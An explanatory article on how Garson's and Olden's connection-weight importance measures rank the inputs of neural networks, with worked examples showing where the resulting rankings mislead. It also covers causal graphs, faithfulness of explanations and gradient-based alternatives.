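# Connection-weight importance measures and causally structured architectures as explanations of neural networks

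## What does it mean to explain a network by its weights or by its structure?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, researchers run it on examples with known answers and adjust the weights a little at a time to bring its outputs closer to those answers. Networks have been trained to predict, for example, students' grades and how proteins fold.

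Anyone with a trained network can read every number in it, but this rarely amounts to understanding. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that the weights and arithmetic account for everything a network does but give people no grasp of the principles behind its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who knows every particle and force exactly but has not yet explained the weather.

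An explanation therefore has to leave out most of the numbers. One way is to use the weights after training to compute a score for each input, called a connection-weight importance measure. Garson's and Olden's measures are examples. Another way is to restrict the connections before training so that they follow a hypothesis about which quantities determine which. People hope to read the internal parts of the resulting structured network as the steps of that hypothesis.

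### A network with one hidden layer

A network with a single layer of units between its inputs and its output is enough to show how the arithmetic works:

y = Σ_j v_j φ(Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j)

Here x_i is the value of input i, for instance a patient's age. Hidden unit j multiplies each input by an input-hidden weight w_ij, adds up the products and a constant b_j (its bias), and passes the sum through an activation function φ. The output y is the sum of the hidden units' results, each multiplied by its hidden-output weight v_j. Common activation functions are the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh curves and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Larger networks stack several such layers.

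Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units with ReLU activation, and one output. Unit 1 has input-hidden weights w_11 = 1 and w_21 = 1 and bias b_1 = −1. Unit 2 has w_12 = 2, w_22 = −2 and b_2 = 0. The hidden-output weights are v_1 = 3 and v_2 = −2. For the inputs x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1, unit 1 receives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and unit 2 receives 4 − 2 + 0 = 2. Both sums are positive, so ReLU does not change them, and the output is 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2.

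The table repeats this calculation for two more pairs of inputs, and then again with x_1 one unit higher.

| Inputs (x_1, x_2) | Hidden units | Output | Output with x_1 raised by 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | 2 and 0 | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| (−2, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the same increase in x_1 lowers the output, raises it or leaves it unchanged, depending on which hidden units are active.

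### Why a coefficient can be read and a weight cannot

In a linear regression, each coefficient has a meaning by itself. The prediction is a constant plus a coefficient times each input, so raising one input by one unit while holding the others fixed changes the prediction by that input's coefficient, whatever the starting point. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. The fitted line predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 points more for each additional point in Portuguese (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91).

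They then fit a three-layer neural network to all the available student attributes. The average squared error on unseen students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single number in the network can be interpreted the way 0.77 can. A large weight may have a positive, neutral or negative effect on the predicted grade, depending on the rest of the model. The same is true of the small network above, where raising w_12 from 2 to 3 lowers the output from 2 to −2 for the inputs (2, 1) but leaves it unchanged for (1, 2), where unit 2 is inactive. If v_2 were +2, the same change would raise the output for (2, 1). Much of this is due to the activation function, because without it the network would reduce to one linear equation and each input would again have a single coefficient.

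However, a coefficient measures an effect on the prediction, and it measures an effect in the world only under further assumptions. The 0.77 does not show that teaching a student more Portuguese would improve her mathematics. *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (2017) gives a medical example in which the variable with a high coefficient in a model of recovery may not be the one a doctor should change to heal the patient.

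### Causal graphs, interventions and decompositions

Researchers use causal graphs to separate effects on a prediction from effects in the world. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause, or parent, to its effect. Each variable also has an equation that gives its value from its parents and, usually, some unobserved noise. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, stresses that these equations assign a value to the effect and may not be rearranged to solve for the cause.

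An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant and keeping all the other equations. This differs from observing that X has the value x. Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* gives the example of ice cream sales and drownings, which rise and fall together because nice weather drives both. Someone who observes high sales can expect more drownings, but intervening to double sales would not change the number of drownings, because the intervention cuts the arrow from weather to sales and there is no arrow from sales to drownings.

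The graph itself is largely an assumption. With only two variables, as Buijsman notes, no test of statistical independence can establish which causes which.

A causal decomposition is a hypothesis of this sort that also includes the intermediate steps. For example, temperature might determine the number of swimmers, an intermediate variable that determines drownings together with the number of lifeguards on duty. Under this hypothesis, lifeguards do not affect the number of swimmers, and temperature affects drownings only through the number of swimmers.

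### Three meanings of an important input

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines each notion of importance by stating what must hold for an input not to matter at all. This section needs only three of these notions.

Functional importance is a property of the trained network alone. An input has it if changing that input while holding the others fixed can change the network's output. An input has predictive importance if withholding it changes the lowest error that a given class of models can reach. It has causal importance if some intervention on the corresponding variable in the world would change the distribution of the outcome itself.

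The beach example can be arranged so that the three kinds of importance all differ. Suppose temperature T, ice cream sales S and drownings Y are measured as deviations from their averages, in suitable units, and are always equal in the data. A network with two hidden units could compute its prediction as φ(S) − φ(−S), where φ is ReLU and every weight on temperature is zero. For S = 3 the result is 3 − 0 = 3, and for S = −2 it is 0 − 2 = −2, so the prediction is always right. Functionally, only sales matter. For prediction, neither input matters, because a model without one can use the other. Causally, only temperature matters. Another training run might have produced a network that uses temperature instead, or half of each, and predicts equally well. The networks' predictions would differ only when sales and temperature differed. If a strike closed the ice cream stalls on a hot day, for example,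 the first network would predict too few drownings.

The problem also arises without exact copies. Vowels used known equations to simulate 10,000 observations of eight predictors and an outcome. One predictor, X, had a causal effect of 2 on the outcome, all of it through a mediator D, and a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. When all eight predictors went into the model, a linear regression gave X a coefficient near zero, and a standard attribution method applied to a neural network also made X look unimportant. H ranked among the most important inputs, even though the simulation had generated it from the outcome and it therefore could not be a cause. Once Vowels removed H and D from the predictors, X became important in both models, although its causal effect had not changed. Vowels designed the data to produce such errors and made all the relations linear, so the simulation does not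 show how common the problem is. It does show that a flexible model and plenty of data do not prevent it.

The choice of meaning can decide whether an input receives any credit. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then applied two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among the inputs. The interventional version breaks the link between an input and the others before measuring its contribution, and gave body mass index no credit. The observational version keeps the correlations in the data, and gave body mass index some credit even though the model did not use it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*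 (2026), the two versions agree only if the inputs are mutually independent.

Chen and colleagues consider both answers legitimate, for different purposes. In a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's values with the average, starting with the highest-ranked inputs. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, which makes that ranking more useful to an applicant who asks what to change. In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. That ranking shares credit among correlated genes, which makes it less likely to miss a cause but does not identify which of the correlated genes is the cause.

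### Faithful to the network, or true of the world

A faithful explanation correctly describes how the network computes its output, whether or not the network is right about the world. This follows the usual definition, as in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adds that even a correct argument for an answer can be unfaithful if the model reached that answer in a different way.

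A medical model that Buijsman discusses shows the difference. It assigned pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than those without. In the hospital data, patients with both conditions went straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment accounted for their better survival. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is a faithful explanation of this model, but a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma could do harm. It would be false to explain the model by saying that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, even though that may be sound medicine. Freiesleben and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish between auditing a model, which means checking it with suspicion, and scientific inference, which means trusting it enough to learn from it.

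An explanation can match a network's outputs without being fully faithful to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's internal activations. "The network copies ice cream sales to the output" is fully behaviourally faithful for the network above, but it leaves out that one hidden unit handles above-average sales and the other handles below-average sales. This omission is easy to see in a network with two hidden units. For language models, however, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

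The word "causal" needs the same care, because a network is itself a causal system in the sense defined above. Its inputs are the parents of its hidden units, the hidden units are the parents of its output, and the formula supplies the equations. One can also intervene on it easily and exactly. In the first example, with inputs (2, 1), setting unit 2 to zero raises the output from 2 to 6. Buijsman hesitates to speak of causation inside software, which he regards as an abstract object, and prefers "counterfactual dependence", but he accepts that the same techniques apply.

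"Causal structure" can thus refer to the graph of the network or to the graph of the world, and the two need not agree. The beach network has connections from sales to its output, even though the graph of the world has no arrow from sales to drownings. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) uses separate names for the variable in the world and the feature that the model receives, since intervening on a feature changes only the model's input. Some researchers try to infer the graph of the world from the graph of a network. Buijsman describes a method by Lachapelle and colleagues that trains small networks to predict each variable from all the others, multiplies the weights along every path from an input to an output, and draws an arrow between two variables if the sum of these products is not zero. The method always yields a complete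 graph but does not guarantee that any particular arrow is correct.

### Which inputs matter, and through which steps

People use connection-weight importance measures to find out which inputs matter. Since the scores come from the weights alone, they can at best measure functional importance. The weights do not show how strongly the inputs were correlated in the data or what an intervention in the world would do. In the beach network, any such measure would rank sales above temperature, which is faithful to the network but does not show how to prevent drownings.

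A structured network is meant to show the steps by which its inputs produce its output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a causal-mechanistic explanation as one that traces a continuous chain of steps from cause to phenomenon, and a ranking of inputs contains no such chain. For the drownings hypothesis, a designer would reserve some hidden units for the number of swimmers, connect them to temperature but not to lifeguards, and let the output depend only on those units and on lifeguards. The designer then claims both that drownings in the world happen this way and that the reserved units represent the number of swimmers after training, and either claim can be true without the other.

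## How do Garson's and Olden's measures turn weights into a ranking?

G. David Garson published his measure in *AI Expert* in 1991. Many of its users know it only from later accounts. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021), in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks*, report that the original article is not available. They took the details from later accounts, including one by A. T. C. Goh in a 1995 engineering journal.

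Ecologists adopted Garson's measure because critics called neural networks a "black box" that gave little insight into how each variable contributed to a prediction. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, describe it as the most commonly used measure in ecology. They instead recommend the connection weight approach, which many users call Olden's measure. Olden and Jackson had used the same score in 2002, in a statistical test of whether an input's importance could be due to chance.

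Hydrologists had a similar reason. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, warn that a network may learn a spurious correlation, and suggest comparing its learned relationships with what is known about the physical process. Engineers have used the measures for many kinds of prediction, including the cost of software projects (*Feature Subset Selection for Software Cost Modelling and Estimation*, 2012) and the strength of glued joints. Kekez and Krzywoń (2022), in *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites*, trained a network on 328 laboratory tests of steel-reinforced strips bonded to concrete. Garson's measure ranked the width of the element as very important, which they think is probably related to how little the width varied between tests.

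The measures are also cheap. Once a network has been trained, computing them takes a few lines of arithmetic and no further data.

### Garson's measure, step by step

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input-hidden weight from x_1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input-hidden weight from x_2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hidden-output weight | 3 | 0.5 |

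The biases and the activation function do not matter here, because none of the measures uses them. With H hidden units, Garson's measure for input i is

I_i = (1/H) Σ_j ( |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj| )

where j runs over the hidden units and k over the inputs.

The calculation starts by adding up the absolute weights entering each hidden unit, which gives 2 + 1 = 3 for unit 1 and 1 + 3 = 4 for unit 2. Dividing each weight by its unit's total gives x_1 a share of 2/3 in unit 1 and 1/4 in unit 2. The shares of x_2 are 1/3 and 3/4. Adding up each input's shares gives 11/12 for x_1 and 13/12 for x_2. The shares within a unit add up to 1, so these totals add up to 2, the number of hidden units. Dividing them by 2 gives 45.8% for x_1 and 54.2% for x_2.

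Garson's measure therefore ranks x_2 first. However, x_2's lead comes from unit 2, and the formula counts the two units equally even though unit 2's hidden-output weight is only a sixth of unit 1's.

### Why the hidden-output weights cancel

Most descriptions of Garson's measure do mention the hidden-output weights. Kingston and colleagues, for example, first multiply each input-hidden weight by the hidden-output weight of the same unit, and only then calculate the shares. With absolute values, the share of input i in unit j becomes

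|w_ij| |v_j| / Σ_k ( |w_kj| |v_j| )

Unit j has only one connection to the output, so every term of the sum contains the same |v_j|. This factors out of the sum and cancels with the |v_j| in the numerator, leaving |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj|, as before.

The same thing happens in software. Beck's *NeuralNetTools* presents an R package of the same name for interpreting neural networks. Its `garson` function, whose source code is published as *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, performs the calculation in four steps. The table applies these steps to the example, and each pair of brackets in its first two rows represents one hidden unit.

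| Code | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `abs(x) * abs(hid_out)` | Multiplies each input-hidden weight by the unit's hidden-output weight | (6, 3) and (0.5, 1.5) |
| `sum_in/rowSums(sum_in)` | Divides by the total for each hidden unit | (0.667, 0.333) and (0.25, 0.75) |
| `colSums(sum_in)` | Adds up the shares of each input | 0.917 and 1.083 |
| `sum_in/sum(sum_in)` | Makes the scores add up to 1 | 0.458 and 0.542 |

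The hidden-output weights appear in the first row but not in the second. Readers can check the result in R with `garson(c(0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 0, 3, 0.5), c(2, 2, 1), bar_plot = FALSE)`, where the zeros are the biases. Replacing the final 0.5 with 500 or 0.0005 does not change the scores. Replacing it with 0 makes the function divide zero by zero and return no usable score for either input.

The cancellation also limits the measure to one output. A network with two outputs has two sets of hidden-output weights, but the formula would produce the same ranking for both outputs. The `garson` function stops with an error if the network has more than one output.

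### Weighting the hidden units by their effect on the output

The output-weighted Garson measure calculates the shares first and multiplies by the hidden-output weights afterwards, so that nothing cancels:

I_i = Σ_j |v_j| ( |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj| ) / Σ_j |v_j|

In the example, x_1 receives 3 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 2.125 and x_2 receives 3 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 1.375. Dividing by the total of 3.5 gives 60.7% for x_1 and 39.3% for x_2. This reverses the ranking, although the network is the same.

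This also happens in published research. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, used two enzymes to remove the colour from a textile dye. They trained a network with six hidden units to predict the speed of the reaction from the ratio of the enzymes, the concentration of the dye and the concentration of the product. They then applied both versions of Garson's measure, as well as Olden's:

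| Input | Garson | Output-weighted Garson | Olden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme ratio | 20.94% | 54.99% | 28.01 |
| Dye concentration | 52.33% | 37.83% | 10.16 |
| Product concentration | 26.73% | 7.19% | −3.64 |

Ding and colleagues published all the weights of their network, and these reproduce every figure in the table. The two versions disagree because they treat the sixth hidden unit differently. Garson's measure counts all six hidden units equally, whereas the output-weighted version gives the sixth about 90% of the total, because its hidden-output weight is 12.85 and those of the other five add up to only 1.37 in absolute value. This changes the enzyme ratio's score, because the ratio has 60% of the weight entering the sixth unit but at most 22% of the weight entering any other.

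Ding and colleagues consider it a drawback that the original measure loses the hidden-output weights, and they give the 55% for the enzyme ratio as their main result. Someone who used only the original measure would have concluded that dye concentration mattered most.

### Different formulas under Garson's name

Researchers do not always make clear which version they used. Kekez and Krzywoń print a formula with only input-hidden weights. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes print one with the hidden-output weights in both numerator and denominator, which looks different but produces the same ranking. They leave out the final division, so their scores sum to the number of hidden units instead of 100%.

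Luo, Gao and colleagues (2021) use the output-weighted formula in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* but call it the "Garson equation". Their network predicts the glucose and the phenolic compounds obtained from maize stalks and leaves, and this formula can rank the inputs separately for each.

*Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* gives a quite different core formula for Garson's method. The formula contains squared weights and multiplies each weight by its own sign, which is the same as taking the absolute value. It sums over the inputs, although the result is supposed to be the contribution of a single input.

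Ecologists have also used a related score called relevance. *Generalizability of Artificial Neural Network Models in Ecological Applications*, a study of nesting blackbirds, defines an input's relevance as the sum of its squared weights divided by the total for all inputs. For the input-hidden weights in the example, the sums are 4 + 1 = 5 for x_1 and 1 + 9 = 10 for x_2, so their relevances are 33.3% and 66.7%. A percentage attributed to "Garson's algorithm" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the formula or, better still, the weights.

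### Olden's measure

Olden's measure multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products, keeping their signs:

O_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

In the example, x_1 has a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5 and x_2 has 1 × 3 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5. x_1 ranks first, as it does with the output-weighted Garson measure.

Because Olden's measure keeps the signs of the weights, a positive path can offset a negative one. If v_2 were −0.5 instead of 0.5, Olden's scores would fall to 5.5 and 1.5, while both versions of Garson's measure would stay the same. Kingston and colleagues argue that an input with opposite effects through two hidden units should count for less, but that taking absolute values makes it count for more.

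Ding and colleagues also print a different formula from the one they used. They describe Olden's measure as using the raw weights, and the scores they report are signed, but their printed formula takes absolute values. With their weights, that formula would give 31.0 for the enzyme ratio, 27.9 for the dye and 8.6 for the product.

Without its activation function, the example network would be the linear equation y = 6.5 x_1 + 4.5 x_2 plus a constant, and Olden's scores would be its coefficients. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* uses this similarity to treat Olden's measure as the counterpart of the coefficients in an older linear method. The same equation holds for ReLU units when all of them are active. In the earlier ReLU network with hidden-output weights of 3 and −2, for example, Olden's score for x_1 is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−2) = −1, which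 matches the change in the output only when both units are active.

Outside this special case, even the sign of a score can differ from the direction of the input's effect. Dye concentration has a positive score in the table from Ding and colleagues, but the response curves they drew from the same network show the reaction slowing as the concentration rises.

Olden's measure also differs from the output-weighted Garson measure in how much each hidden unit counts. The Garson version first converts the weights entering a unit to shares, so their overall size has no effect. If both weights entering unit 2 were four times as large, the shares would still be 1/4 and 3/4, and neither version of Garson's measure would change. Olden's scores would become 8 for x_1 and 9 for x_2, reversing the ranking.

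All of these measures depend on the inputs' units. If x_1 were recorded in a unit half as large, its values would double, and a network with half the weights on x_1 would make the same predictions. But Olden's score for x_1 would drop from 6.5 to 3.25, below that of x_2. Researchers usually avoid this by rescaling all inputs to a common range before training. Ding and colleagues used −1 to 1, and Kekez and Krzywoń used 0 to 1. The scores then depend on how widely each input varied in the data.

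*Variable importance using connection weights*, the R Documentation page for the `olden` function in NeuralNetTools, advises users to interpret only the relative size and sign of scores within one network and not to compare scores between networks.

### Networks with several hidden layers

Olden's measure extends easily to deeper networks, where each path simply contains more weights. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, calculate it one layer at a time, starting from the output:

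R_i = Σ_j w_ij R_j

Here R_j is the score of unit j in the next layer, and the output has a score of 1. This amounts to multiplying the weight matrices of all the layers together. Koenen and Wright point out that the method ignores all biases and activation functions.

For example, suppose the two hidden units feed two further units, A and B, instead of the output. Unit 1 has a weight of 1 to each of them. Unit 2 has a weight of 0.5 to A and 0 to B. The weights from A and B to the output are 1 and 2. Working backwards from the output, we get a score of 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 for unit 1 and 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0.5 for unit 2. These scores equal the hidden-output weights of the original network, so the inputs again score 6.5 and 4.5. Adding up the four paths from x_1 also gives 2 + 4 + 0.5 + 0 = 6.5.

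The number of paths grows quickly. In a network with hidden layers of 5, 7 and 6 units, each input has 210 paths to a single output, but the layer-by-layer calculation does not need to list them. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* used Olden's measure this way to rank genes in a network trained on blood pressure data, but noted that no method of estimating importance is a gold standard.

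Some networks also have skip connections, which run directly from an input to the output. The `olden` function adds their weights to the score, but the manual recommends caution because the original method did not include this step.

Garson's measure has no equally obvious extension to networks with more than one hidden layer, because the shares could be calculated at several points in the network. The `garson` function rejects such networks, as well as those with skip connections. For *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation*, the researchers had to write their own version for two hidden layers.

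### Testing whether a score could be due to chance

Any trained network gives its inputs some score, even if none of them has anything to do with the outcome. Olden and Jackson's randomisation test estimates how large such scores would be by chance. Kingston and colleagues describe a variation of it with the following steps:

1. Train a network on the original data and record the score of each input.
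2. Shuffle the outcomes, so that each set of inputs is paired with an outcome from a randomly chosen case.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record its scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

An input passes the test if its original score is more extreme than 95% of its scores in the shuffled networks. Since Olden's scores can be negative, the comparison has to use either absolute values or both ends of the distribution.

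The p-value is the proportion of scores at least as extreme as the original one. Suppose 20 of 999 shuffled networks give x_1 a score of 6.5 or more in absolute value. Counting the original network, the p-value is 21/1,000, or about 0.02. If the inputs had no relationship to the outcome, a score this large would occur about 2% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that x_1 is irrelevant, and it does not measure how strongly x_1 affects the output.

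Shuffling the outcomes breaks their link to all the inputs at once but preserves the correlations among the inputs. A small p-value therefore does not show that an input adds predictive information beyond the others. In the beach example, ice cream sales could easily get a significant score, although temperature would have predicted the outcome just as well.

The choice of measure also affects the test. Garson's scores always add up to 100%, so two equally important inputs would each receive about 50%, which would also be their average in the shuffled networks. The test could therefore miss both. Kingston and colleagues used Olden's measure for the inputs because they considered Garson's potentially misleading.

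They adapted Garson's measure to the hidden units by calculating the share of each input's connection to the output that runs through each unit. In the example, x_1 has products of 6 through unit 1 and 0.5 through unit 2, so unit 1's share is 92.3%. For x_2, the products are 3 and 1.5, so unit 1's share is 66.7%. Averaging the two shares gives unit 1 an importance of 79.5%. The hidden-output weights do not cancel here, because each input's products are summed across both hidden units.

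Kingston and colleagues then removed the inputs and hidden units that failed the test, retrained the network and repeated the process until all the remaining ones were significant. On simulated data in which only three of 15 inputs mattered, this procedure kept only those three, after four rounds with one training algorithm and seven with another. Each round required training many new networks, so using the test sacrifices much of the speed that makes these measures attractive.

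Researchers can apply the same test to individual connections. *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* recommends removing the insignificant ones before drawing a neural interpretation diagram, which shows the weights as lines between units. Such diagrams are most useful for networks with few units and connections.

The test does not show how much the scores would vary if the network were retrained on the original data from different starting weights. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes examined this directly by training a network ten times to predict weekly radon levels in an underground laboratory from the previous 12 weeks, and plotting the range of scores as well as the average. Both measures ranked the most recent week first, but Olden's scores fell more steeply for earlier weeks.

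## Why can a weight-based ranking be wrong about a network that predicts well?

The effect of an input on a network's output depends on the weights, the biases, the activation function and the values of all the inputs. Garson's and Olden's measures use only the weights, so they can misrank the inputs even when the network makes no errors. The networks in this section are small enough to check by hand. We assume each one predicts its outcome perfectly, so any mistake in the ranking comes from the measure.

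### The gradient and Olden's measure

The gradient of a network consists of one number for each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. For a network with one hidden layer, the calculation follows the path of a small change. Let z_j be the total input to hidden unit j, including its bias. If x_i rises by a small amount d, z_j rises by w_ij d. The unit's result then changes by φ'(z_j) w_ij d, where φ'(z_j) is the slope of the activation function at z_j, and the output changes by v_j times as much. Adding up the hidden units and dividing by d gives

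dy/dx_i = Σ_j v_j φ'(z_j) w_ij

Olden's measure is this sum with every slope set to 1, so it is exact for a linear network, whose activation function returns its input unchanged. Kingston and colleagues came close to this case with simulated data whose three relevant inputs had true coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5. Their pruning procedure removed all the hidden units, and one of the resulting networks had scores of 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56.

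A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 when its total input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so inactive units add nothing to the sum. Olden's score of −1 for x_1 in the first example network is therefore right only when both units are active.

A sigmoid unit's slope is at most 1/4 and shrinks towards zero as its total input moves away from zero. At a total input of 4, it is about 0.018. Slopes usually differ between units and from case to case, so they can change the ranking, whereas a slope shared by all units would reduce every score by the same factor. Because slopes differ, dye concentration could have a positive Olden score in the enzyme network of Ding and colleagues even though the predicted reaction slowed as the concentration rose.

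Large weights can be especially misleading in units whose activation function flattens out at large inputs. If x ranges from −1 to 1, tanh(10x) already covers almost the whole range from −1 to 1. Raising the weight from 10 to 100 multiplies Olden's score by ten but barely changes the range of the unit's output.

### An important input with a score of zero

Consider a network with three ReLU units and three inputs, which are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1:

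y = φ(x_1 − x_2) + φ(x_2 − x_1) + 0.1 φ(x_3)

The first unit is active when x_1 is larger than x_2, and the second when x_2 is larger. Together they compute the distance between the two inputs. For example, they contribute 0.5 to the output if x_1 is 0.8 and x_2 is 0.3, and also if the two values are swapped.

| Input | Garson | Output-weighted Garson | Olden |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 33.3% | 47.6% | 0 |
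| x_2 | 33.3% | 47.6% | 0 |
| x_3 | 33.3% | 4.8% | 0.1 |

Olden's measure ranks x_3 first and gives the other two inputs zero importance. Garson's measure gives all three the same score. The variance of the distance between x_1 and x_2 is 1/18, and the variance of 0.1 x_3 is 0.01 × 1/12 = 1/1,200, so x_3 accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance of the output. Someone who used Olden's scores to choose a single input for a simpler model would lose the other 98.5%. Only the output-weighted Garson measure ranks the inputs correctly here.

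Olden's score for x_1 is zero because the weight products along its two paths are 1 and −1, which sum to zero. But these paths are never active at the same time, so their effects never offset each other in a prediction.

Averaging the correct gradients across cases does not solve the problem, because the slope for x_1 is 1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half, so it again averages to zero. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) avoids this by squaring the slopes, averaging them over the training data and taking the square root. In the example, this gives 1 for x_1, 1 for x_2 and 0.1 for x_3.

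Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, present an R package that calculates the gradient for every case in a dataset and reports the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of each input's slopes. They tested it on simulated data with the outcome X_1² − 0.5 X_2 plus a little noise, and a third input, X_3, that had no effect. The slope of X_1² is 2X_1, which was negative for half of the cases and positive for the other half, so the slopes largely cancel when averaged. In a trained network with ten hidden units, X_2 had a nearly constant slope, and X_3 had a mean and standard deviation close to zero. X_1 also had a mean slope near 0, but its standard deviation was near 2, so the mean alone would have made it look as irrelevant as X_3.

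Their data on electricity demand in Madrid show a similar pattern. Demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning. In the network they trained on these data, temperature had a negative slope at low values and a positive slope at high values. Any measure that reduces these slopes to one signed number will understate the effect of temperature.

In practice, the slopes can agree with the weights. When Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to identify iris species from petal and sepal size, the mean slopes for one species resembled Olden's scores and the root mean squares of the slopes resembled Garson's, though someone with only the weights could not have known this in advance.

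They also claim that the slopes hardly depend on the network's structure or starting weights as long as it predicts accurately, whereas Olden's scores do. But they generated their test inputs independently of one another. When inputs are correlated, as in the beach example, networks with very different slopes can predict equally well.

### An irrelevant input with a high score

Taking absolute values prevents opposite paths from cancelling, but sometimes they should cancel. Suppose a network contains the same hidden unit twice, with hidden-output weights of 5 and −5:

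y = 5 φ(x_1) − 5 φ(x_1) + φ(x_2)

The first two terms always cancel, so x_1 has no effect on the output. The output-weighted Garson measure still gives x_1 10/11 (91%) of the total importance, and Garson's original measure gives it 67%. Olden's measure correctly scores x_1 at 0 and x_2 at 1.

The error does not require two exact copies, which training is unlikely to produce. If the second hidden-output weight were −4.8 instead of −5, raising a positive x_1 by one would raise the output by only 0.2, compared with 1 for x_2. The output-weighted Garson measure would still give x_1 90.7% of the importance.

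Kingston and colleagues had this kind of cancellation in mind when they argued that opposite effects through two hidden units should reduce an input's importance. Their argument is right for this network but not for the previous one, even though x_1 has one positive and one negative path of equal strength in both. The paths offset each other if the two units are active in the same cases, and the weights alone do not always show whether they are.

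### Units that are rarely or never active

None of the measures uses the biases, although a bias can determine whether a unit does anything. The following network again has independent inputs between 0 and 1:

y = φ(x_1) + 4 φ(x_2 + b)

Changing the bias b of the second unit has a large effect on the importance of x_2:

| Bias b | Cases in which the second unit is active | Share of the output's variance due to x_2 |
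|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.1% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 83.3% |
| −0.9 | 10% | 5.6% |
| −2 | 0% | 0% |

In every row, Olden's scores are 1 for x_1 and 4 for x_2, Garson's measure gives each input 50%, and the output-weighted version gives x_2 80%. In the last row, x_2 cannot affect the output, because the second unit would need a value above 2 to become active.

*Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) makes the same objection to measures based on connection weights, noting that the outgoing weights of an inactive unit do not reflect its importance. The paper predicts that such measures will do poorly in deeper networks, where a path passes through several units. In a ReLU network, one inactive unit blocks the whole path.

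The third row also shows a weakness of the root mean square of the slopes. x_2 has a slope of 4 in a tenth of the cases and 0 in the rest, so its root mean square is √1.6, or about 1.26. That is higher than x_1's value of 1, even though x_2 accounts for only 5.6% of the variance. The slopes measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in an input, while the share of variance measures how much of the output's variation comes from that input. An input that strongly affects the output in only a few cases can therefore rank high by slope and low by share of variance.

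Almost flat units may explain a result from Kingston and colleagues. They compared a network with the three correct inputs and no hidden units to one with all 15 inputs and two hidden units. The two had nearly the same root mean squared error (0.544 and 0.542), and their plotted outputs almost overlapped. But in the larger network, two irrelevant inputs had Olden scores of about 3.5, while the highest absolute score of any relevant input was 1.34. They concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship.

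If the prediction had risen by 3.5 for each unit of these two inputs, the outputs of the two networks could hardly have overlapped. The gradient formula suggests that the high scores may instead have come from a hidden unit with large weights and a slope close to zero for most of the data. In that case the ranking was wrong about the network, and the network was less wrong than it seemed. Kingston and colleagues do not give the separate weights needed to check this.

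### One function, many sets of weights

In a ReLU network, a weight-based ranking can also change even though the function the network computes stays the same. If the total input to a ReLU unit becomes ten times as large, so does its output. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

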